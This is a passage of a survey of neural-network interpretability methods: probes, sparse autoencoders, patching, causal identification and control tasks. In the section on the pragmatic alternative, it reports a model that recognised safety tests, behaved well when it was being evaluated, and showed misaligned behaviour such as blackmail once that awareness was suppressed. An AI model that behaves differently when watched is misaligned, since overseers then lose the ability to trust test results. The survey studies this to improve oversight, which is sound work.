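# What probing, feature analysis and intervention show about the internal organisation of neural networks

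## Activations, probes, features and interventions

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimisation program runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

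Researchers study a trained network by training small classifiers to predict properties of the input from the network's internal activations, breaking those activations into simpler parts, or changing them mid-computation and observing the effect on the output. From such experiments, they draw conclusions like "this model represents grammatical tense". Such a claim can mean quite different things, and an experiment that supports a modest reading may not settle whether a stronger one is true.

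### Layers and the residual stream

A network computes in stages called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation at each token's position in each layer. Most of the methods described below treat an activation of d numbers geometrically, as a vector, or point in d-dimensional space. A single entry of the vector is called a unit or, in some layers, a neuron. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input.

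Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector h₀, its embedding. Each layer then has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that in "She drove her car" the vector at "her" can take in material from "She". The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. After two layers, the vector at a position is

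h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where each a is an attention output and each m an MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by adding in the product of another. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

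The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, and a head often works with only 64 or 128 of these dimensions, so different heads can exchange different information without interfering. Dimensions are still scarce relative to neurons. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

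### Units, directions and subspaces

The simplest way for a network to represent a property would be to dedicate one unit to it, such as a unit whose activation is high when a sentence is in the past tense and low otherwise. Some units behave roughly like this. Many others are polysemantic, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box* as responding to several, often unrelated concepts.

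Many units can also represent a property jointly. In a network with two units, past-tense sentences might produce the activations (2, 1) and (0, 3), and present-tense sentences (2, −1) and (0, 1). The first unit doesn't distinguish the tenses, since it takes the values 2 and 0 in both. The second is ambiguous when it equals 1. But the sum of the two is always 3 for the past and 1 for the present. A weighted sum like this defines a direction in activation space, here the diagonal, and measures how far an activation extends along it.

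Several directions together span a subspace, which is useful for a property with more than two values. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied English tense (past, present, future) and aspect (simple, progressive, perfect, perfect progressive) in the open language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They estimated a direction for each value. In Llama, the axis from past to future was almost at right angles to the axis from perfect to progressive, with a cosine of 0.02.

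A feature is a direction, subspace or learned coordinate that researchers propose as a unit of the network's organisation. Usage varies. Barez and colleagues, for example, also require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour.

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match changes the value of every unit but not the network's output, which is a mathematical reason to prefer directions to single units there. If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied on the left by a rotation R, each activation h becomes Rh. If every matrix W that reads from the stream is also replaced by WR⁻¹, each layer receives WR⁻¹Rh = Wh, as before. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that can mostly be folded into the neighbouring weights.) The same method does not work inside an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation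 would mix the neurons before it acts. The individual axes there therefore have a computational role, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

### Three kinds of evidence

A probe is a separate model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. The network itself stays fixed. The usual choice is a linear probe,

y = g(Wh + b)

which learns the weights W and the offset b from labelled examples, while g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability that the sentence is in the past tense. For a yes-or-no property W is a single row, and the prediction depends on which side of a flat boundary the activation lies. Klerings and colleagues trained probes for tense on sentences from a labelled set of 1,543 and tested them on 281 others. At the best layer the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 1.0 in both models. It was already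 above 0.9 on the embeddings, before any layer had run, so much of what the probe needed was there in the words themselves.

Dictionary methods start without labels. They rebuild each activation from a stock of directions:

h = Dz + b + error

The columns of D are the directions, and there are usually many more of them than h has entries. The vector z gives the amount of each direction, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns D together with a rule for computing z from h. Common settings of one variant allow between 32 and 150 nonzero entries in z at a time. Researchers then infer what a column might stand for from the inputs that activate it. Finding a column that is active on past-tense verbs, for example, would not by itself show that D is the only or the best way to divide up the activations, since different dictionaries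 can rebuild them about equally well.

Probes and dictionaries leave the computation as it is. An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run:

output = f(x; h ← h′)

Here x is the input and h′ the replacement. In an ablation, h′ is the activation with some component removed, for instance set to zero or to its mean. In patching, h′ comes from a run on another input. In steering, h′ is h plus a multiple of some direction. When Klerings and colleagues steered tense while the models generated a sentence with no prescribed content, 94% of Llama's outputs and 96% of Qwen's were well formed and in the target tense, at the best layer and strength they found. The effect depended heavily on where they added the direction. When Llama had to repeat "It is snowing.", adding the past direction just before the verb gave "It was snowing." Adding it at the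 end of the prompt changed nothing, and adding it at every step of the generation produced a sentence beginning "It was a day". The direction influences tense but does not seem to control tense alone. Steering towards the present turned a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean into one about a 25-year-old vegetarian.

### Five claims about the past tense

Suppose a researcher has run all three kinds of experiment on whether a sentence is in the past tense. There are five things the researcher might go on to claim:

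1. The property is decodable. Some probe of a stated kind predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline.
2. The network represents it. An internal state carries the property, the network uses that state as standing for the past tense, and the state can be wrong about it.
3. The network uses it. In normal operation the information makes a difference to some later computation or output.
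4. The property has a hidden variable of its own, an unobserved quantity that distinguishes past from non-past and helps to explain the pattern of activations.
5. It is a step in a particular algorithm. The network works out the tense by a certain procedure and feeds the result into a certain next step.

The later claims are more demanding, but they do not always imply the earlier ones, since a state can affect the output without representing tense. For each step, a hypothetical network shows how one claim can be true and the next false.

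Suppose a network counts the letters in a sentence. Its early layers record which words are present, since it has to add up their lengths. A probe on these activations can learn to detect "walked", "was" and "said", and so predict the past tense well. Tense is decodable, but no state of the network represents it, so none could misrepresent it.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, tested whether probes could tell the tense of a sentence's main verb, past or present, from a vector for the whole sentence. Guessing gives 50%. No main-verb form occurred in both the training and the test sentences. Averaging ready-made word vectors, which discards word order, gave 89.1%. One type of recurrent network with random weights, fed the same word vectors, reached 89.2%, and 90.5% after training on translation into German. The other verbs in a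 sentence usually share the main verb's tense, so the probe could have relied on them.

A network can represent something without using it to produce a given answer. For example, a story-writing network might have a state that is high for the past tense, which its later layers use to produce the next verb. If it reads "These days they put the chairs away at six", the state may go high by mistake because "put" has the same form in both tenses. The error then affects the next verb, and the story continues "and locked the door". If the same network is asked which language the sentence is in, the state takes its usual value and still represents tense, but no change to it alters the answer. A claim that a network uses a representation therefore needs to name the output it concerns.

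The next network has one unit for each of the twelve English combinations of tense and aspect, from "drove" to "will have been driving". Exactly one is active at a time, and later layers use it to choose the verb form. Switching off the unit for "was driving" and switching on the one for "is driving" changes the tense of the output, so the network uses information about tense. A linear probe can also detect the past tense perfectly by adding up the four past units. But nothing in the network varies with tense alone. It has one hidden variable with twelve values, which the experimenter grouped into past and non-past. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) gives a parallel example in which each pair of shape and colour has its own neuron. A linear probe can predict "red" there, although the code has no "red" feature.

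The tense and aspect directions in Llama are perpendicular, but this does not rule out a code of this sort. In the twelve-unit network, if each of the twelve forms is equally common, the difference between the average activations for future and past sentences is exactly perpendicular to the difference between those for perfect and progressive sentences.

Finally, suppose two networks each have a proper variable for the tense of the main clause, and their later layers use it in the same way. The first network sets the variable by finding the main verb and reading its tense, while the second uses whichever tense is most common among all the verbs. Both are right about "The man who bought the house sold it", but the second is wrong about "The man who bought the house and painted it lives abroad", because two of the three verbs are in the past tense and the main verb is in the present. Such sentences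 are uncommon. In the test set of Conneau and colleagues, the main verb's tense was also the majority tense 95.2% of the time. A researcher who probed and patched the variable on ordinary sentences would see nearly the same results in both networks, and could easily conclude by mistake that the second one parses sentences.

### Why reading every weight is not enough

A researcher with a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activation and repeat any experiment, but still has to infer how the network works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that after training its millions of weights give a complete description of it. Yet nobody they know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights and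 the elementary operations. They suspect that part of the difficulty is that a trained network, like Go, may not compress into a short set of rules. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but no comparably short set is known for Go.

Full access to a system does not guarantee that anyone will find a short description of it, even where one exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors. Engineers know exactly how this chip works. The simulated chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing transistors one at a time had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. The interventions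 were clean and their causal effects were real, but an observer could wrongly conclude from them that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors make up adders and other simple circuits, and a game fails when it depends on the broken circuit.

Researchers could use textbooks to find the mistake about the chip, but no textbook describes how a trained network is organised, and its numbers fit more than one account. For example, rotating the residual stream changes every unit without changing the network's behaviour. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out that without some interpretation, one can only name the vectors as the representations and the forward pass, the calculation from input to output, as the algorithm. That description fits any network, whether or not it processes tense. To learn more, a researcher has to specify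 which quantity would answer the question (the estimand) and which rival accounts would fit the same evidence (the equivalence class).

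## When evidence settles a claim about internal structure

If a probe detects the past tense in 95% of test sentences, that result shows how well the probe works on such sentences, but it doesn't show whether the network has a state that stands for the past tense. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, separate such questions using terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, and an estimator is a procedure for approximating it from data. The hypotheses that fit the evidence and the stated assumptions form an equivalence class, and an estimand is identifiable if all of them give it the same value.

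The letter-counting network and the story-writing network described earlier might both give 95%, though only the second represents tense. Testing on a million more sentences would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not rule out either network.

### Validation and identification

Researchers usually support a claim about internal structure with a score, such as a probe's accuracy or the change in output after a patch. Lin and Liu (2026) call this validation in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. Identification is the further step of showing why the result supports the proposed structure and no other, and it depends on assumptions that the score does not test. For example, a patch may change the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. Steering with a feature from a dictionary may work even if many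 other dictionaries would work equally well. If ablating a direction has no effect, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A close match between a network and a proposed algorithm may be produced by the optimiser used to find it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour. The usual test is to set every node outside the proposed circuit to 0 and see whether the output is still right.

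| Proposed circuit | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test, which covers only the first two columns of outputs. Preferring smaller circuits would wrongly rule out the pair and give no reason to choose between A and B, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged. The last two columns show the outputs when one node is set to 1 by hand. If a circuit that leaves out a node were correct, changing that node would have no effect. Here it does have an effect, so only the pair fits all the outputs.

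Méloux and colleagues write the general problem as a choice of the explanation e that minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. The researcher decides which questions to ask, which explanations to consider and how to measure error. The task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. When at least one candidate answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. If several remain, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them, which in the example means saying that either pathway is enough. The example is easy because anyone can see which two interventions to add. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions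 that separate them.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much the circuit found in GPT-2 small depends on the analyst's settings. The task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". Mahale ran one circuit-finding library under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the required score. Early layers dominated 48% of these results and late layers 44%, and two results picked at random disagreed about the dominant layers 57% of the time. Differences in circuit size account for much of this disagreement. Among circuits of equal size it was 27%, compared with 38% for randomly drawn circuits, so the method did find out something about GPT-2. But a statement such as "the early layers do this" partly reflects the analyst's settings. Mahale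 tested only this model and task.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level is not in general enough to answer questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activation at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

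At the level of association, the question is whether h predicts refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from an activation h in some layer, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. A concept in an earlier layer might affect both h and the output. For instance, the mention of a weapon might raise h and, by a separate route, lead the model to refuse. Then h would predict refusal even though changing h would not affect whether the model refuses.

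An intervention tests exactly that. The researcher replaces h with a chosen value h′ and compares

p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y)

The "do" means that the researcher set the value instead of waiting for a prompt that happens to produce it. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher can say that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that h is the only refusal mechanism, because other components might have the same effect. It also does not show that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training.

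A counterfactual question concerns a single case. The model has complied with a particular harmful prompt x₀, and the researcher asks which replacement h′ would have made it refuse:

y with h ← h′, on input x₀, equals 1

An answer supports a claim about that one run, but extending the claim to other inputs requires a model of how the variables depend on one another.

The same average effect can come from different changes in individual cases. Suppose an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts. It may have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals and left the rest alone, or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. The second case would be alarming if the 20 prompts that were no longer refused were harmful.

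A researcher can easily check what a particular edit does to a particular prompt by running the prompt twice with the same random seed, once with the edit and once without. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, but they mean claims about interventions that nobody has run. The researcher also has to specify what stays fixed. If later layers compensate when a component is removed, whether the component was necessary depends on whether those layers are allowed to compensate.

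Even evidence at the right level does not always settle a claim. In the network with two copies of X, setting a node to 0 is a real intervention, but three circuits are still consistent with the result. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a gap between existence and uniqueness. Patching can show that some circuit has the effect, but calling it "the circuit" suggests that it is the only one.

### Two audits of published claims

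Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 to see how often published wording goes beyond the evidence. They rated each claim's method and wording separately as association, intervention or counterfactual, from lowest to highest. Probing counted as association and patching as intervention. For wording, "predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) had wording at a higher level than their method. The gap was one level in 76 cases, typically a patching experiment described in language that suggested a complete or unique mechanism, and two levels in the other 23.

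Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. The seven models found a gap in 34% to 66% of claims, with Opus at 42% this time. All seven assigned the wording the same level for only about a third of the claims.

The rate of gaps found in the audit depends on how one reads a few common verbs. The codebook treats "encodes" as counterfactual, but a checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which is how many researchers use it. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. They did not lower a claim's level for hedges such as "may encode" or for qualifications elsewhere in the paper, and they did not formally stratify their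 sample. The audit therefore supports the modest conclusion that a reader could take about half of these claims to mean more than the experiments establish. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and the results of one paper whose wording they considered too strong had been replicated by several groups.

Lin and Liu looked for statements of the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from the experiment. In their first audit, one coder searched ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers offered a validation score as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

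In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers from only the title, the abstract and details such as the venue and year. They found no dedicated section either, but an abstract is unlikely to reveal one, so this adds little to the first result. They agreed poorly on whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The number of papers that substituted validation for identification was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. The search of the ten papers is better evidence, although ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the practice is.

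Lin and Liu propose that any paper with a causal claim should name its identification strategy, list its assumptions, test at least one of them and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. One of their examples is a 2023 paper in which Wang and colleagues described a circuit for the same task that Mahale later used. Wang and colleagues would have had to state their assumptions that the circuit contained all the relevant pathways and that patching did not activate other pathways. One objection is that these statements would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers would need guidance on telling real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist.

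### The dead salmon

A good score is weak evidence for a structure unless we know what the score would be if the structure were absent. The best-known demonstration is *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, in which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Then they tested 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, for a difference between activity during the photographs and activity at rest.

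Sixteen voxels were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Running 8,064 tests at that threshold should produce about eight false positives. After the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a much more lenient threshold. All the major analysis packages offered such corrections, but for the journal version, Bennett and colleagues checked 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 were done without them.

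Méloux and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks. To make a dead salmon, a researcher can take a network's architecture, fill it with random weights and repeat the whole analysis. If the trained network scores T and there are B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

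One study trained probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did far better than guessing, but no layer's probes did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions.

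Correcting for multiple tests would not have changed this, because the probes really are better than chance. But chance is the wrong comparison. Random layers do not erase their input, and the words of a review reveal a good deal about whether the writer liked the film. The recurrent network with random weights that Conneau and colleagues tested did well on tense for a similar reason. So a layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the probe's score isn't evidence that the network learned to compute it.

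The right baseline depends on the question. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed the small language model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, to see what those layers added. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random layers, so the later layers do seem to have learned something about geography.

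Researchers have also extracted plausible-looking features from random networks and matched random networks to proposed algorithms. Outperforming a random network is only weak evidence for a claim about internal structure, though. A network with one unit for each combination of tense and aspect could easily outperform random versions of itself on tense and still have no variable for tense.

### The pragmatic alternative

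Some researchers doubt that the field should spend much effort establishing a network's exact structure. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, proposes judging methods by their success on well-chosen tasks. A team starts from a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on current models and would indicate progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

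The proposal grew partly out of disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, but it was never clear what a somewhat lower error meant for anything else. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, they had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but the SAE probes mostly did not. SAEs were more helpful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

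The proposal's main success story comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked at least as well as anything the sparse autoencoders provided. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model when they did this.

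Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports conclusions about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. They consider the SAE probes an example, because the training data did not determine which features would carry over to new data. In another example, the work on Sonnet, Nanda and colleagues report that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike the chosen direction, did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. Stopping those remarks was therefore not enough to determine which direction to use. An increase in bad behaviour is also ambiguous, because an intervention might cause new misbehaviour rather than reveal existing misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call checking which has happened a core difficulty.

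A pragmatist can reply that Nanda and colleagues already tell researchers to test on different data and to look for ways that success on the proxy might not mean success on the goal. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only statements like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A proxy task can also test a claim about mechanism. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Such tests rule out rival explanations one at a time, without proving that only one is left. Identification proofs, meanwhile, hold only under assumptions that researchers must check in the actual network. But a benchmark needs a baseline as much as a probe does, and Méloux and colleagues point out that without one it can also produce spurious findings ("dead salmons").

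The disagreement matters most when nobody can test the real goal. If a monitor will run on the same model and kind of data as its benchmark, a good benchmark result may be enough, whatever structure the monitor picks up. But Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can rarely study their ultimate goals directly, because those goals concern future models. Confidence that a method will work on future models then has to come from its record on earlier ones or from a claim about the structure it relies on. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the older aim of understanding networks completely and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

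### Inferring a mechanism step by step

Pearl's levels sort questions by the kind of evidence they need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws finer distinctions, several of them within the level of intervention. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same problems for longer.

Every inference about internal structure depends on how researchers measured the system. Patching results, for instance, can change when researchers corrupt the input differently. The choice of a neuron, feature or circuit as the unit of analysis is also a hypothesis to test. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them, so a study of single neurons alone would have missed this information.

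The next principle is that a system can contain information that it does not use. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Hu and colleagues call all decodable information "represented", a weaker sense of the word than in the list of five claims about tense.

Even when a component makes a difference, its role may be unclear. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its song, but the bird recovers from the problems caused by permanently destroying that region. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so we can't tell from the immediate effect what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component is thought to perform, and predicting which later quantities should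 change after an intervention and which should not.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to show how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts what it will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. As with the two copies of X, silencing only one half would have misled the experimenters about how much the system depends on it.

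The last principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and models. Some circuits carry out much the same algorithm at different stages of training, even though the attention heads that implement it change. In that case the algorithm is a better unit of explanation than the heads, and the researcher has to revise the original choice of unit. Hu and colleagues therefore present the principles as questions to revisit in whatever order the evidence requires, and do not expect one study to answer them all.

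## Decodable information

Belinkov and others once hoped to learn a good deal from a probe's accuracy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, collects early statements that a successful probe shows that the network stores a property in readable form, and that a failed one suggests the property is missing. The argument from success runs as follows:

1. The probe predicts the property from the activations, on inputs outside its training set.
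2. The probe could not have done this through its own learning alone.
3. Therefore the activations are organised by the property.

Testing the first premise requires comparing the probe's score with a reference point. Belinkov asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% is high or low. It is unimpressive if always guessing the most common answer is right 85% of the time. Researchers also compare the score with those of probes trained on simpler inputs, such as ready-made word vectors, and with upper limits, such as human accuracy. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network, which is why the second premise has caused most of the difficulty.

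### The information-theoretic objection

The second premise assumes a difference between reading information out of activations and learning to work it out from them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no such difference. They measure what the activations R reveal about a property T by their mutual information:

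I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between a property T and the activations R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the entropy of T, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Researchers can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected log loss, which penalises giving the right answer a low probability, is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

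The objection follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality: no calculation on a sentence can produce more information about T than the sentence already contained. If the network also gives different activations to different sentences, someone could in principle work back from the activations to the sentence, so no information has been lost either. Then

I(T; activations) = I(T; sentence)

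A network that keeps sentences distinct preserves all the information in them, even if its weights are random. A perfect probe for parts of speech, for example, would therefore measure how far sentences determine them, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct activations mild because, ignoring the rounding that computers do, two vectors of real numbers almost never coincide exactly. But their experiments show that being able to recover the sentence in principle does not much help a probe with limited training data. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information as fastText's, since they identify the word and also reflect its context. Yet in six of eleven languages, BERT's estimated information about parts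 of speech was slightly lower. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. They accept that a network might make information easier to extract, and recommend that future work define "easier".

### Usable information

An intercepted message in code may contain complete information about an enemy's plans and be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on who is doing the predicting. Let V be the set of predictors allowed, for instance all linear probes. The usable information that activations h give about a property y is

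I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

where H_V(y | h) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve with h, and H_V(y) is the lowest it can achieve without h. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Suppose that two units, a and b, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the property is whether they differ. The two values determine the property, so the mutual information is one bit. But a logistic regression, which can only use a weighted sum of the units, does best by predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If the next layer computes (a − b)², the same kind of probe can predict the property perfectly, and the usable information is one bit.

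Measuring usable information answers the objection that all layers must contain the same information, but the result depends on V, the family of predictors allowed. Linear probes are a natural choice because each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, and many researchers expect networks to represent concepts as directions (the linear representation hypothesis). But later layers also compute nonlinear functions, so they may use information that a linear probe cannot. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitably limited families of predictors, estimates of usable information become reliable with enough data, but no amount of data determines which family matches the rest of the network.

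### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. It tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers. One task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might always be a verb and "the" always a plural noun. Nothing in ELMo's training would have organised it around these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

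The results below are for ELMo's first recurrent layer. In the second task, the probe had to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. A subject, for example, depends on its verb.

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
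| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Grammatical head | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

For parts of speech, the larger probe is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate but much better at learning meaningless labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Choosing a probe for grammatical heads is harder because the multilayer probe is three percentage points more accurate than the bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix. The extra accuracy might come from information that ELMo encodes nonlinearly, or from the probe's greater capacity to learn.

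Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on the first recurrent layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe uses this to help predict the part of speech.

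Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memory is part of knowing a language. Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe, because the activations can make random labels easier to learn, for instance by making each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

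High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe has merely memorised a list of words. The probe could still have relied on a word's neighbours, its ending or anything else that correlates with the real labels but not with the random ones. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

### Description length

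Two probes may reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by imagining that Alice has to send Bob the labels for a set of activations that he can already see. If both of them have a trained probe p, she can do it in

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) bits

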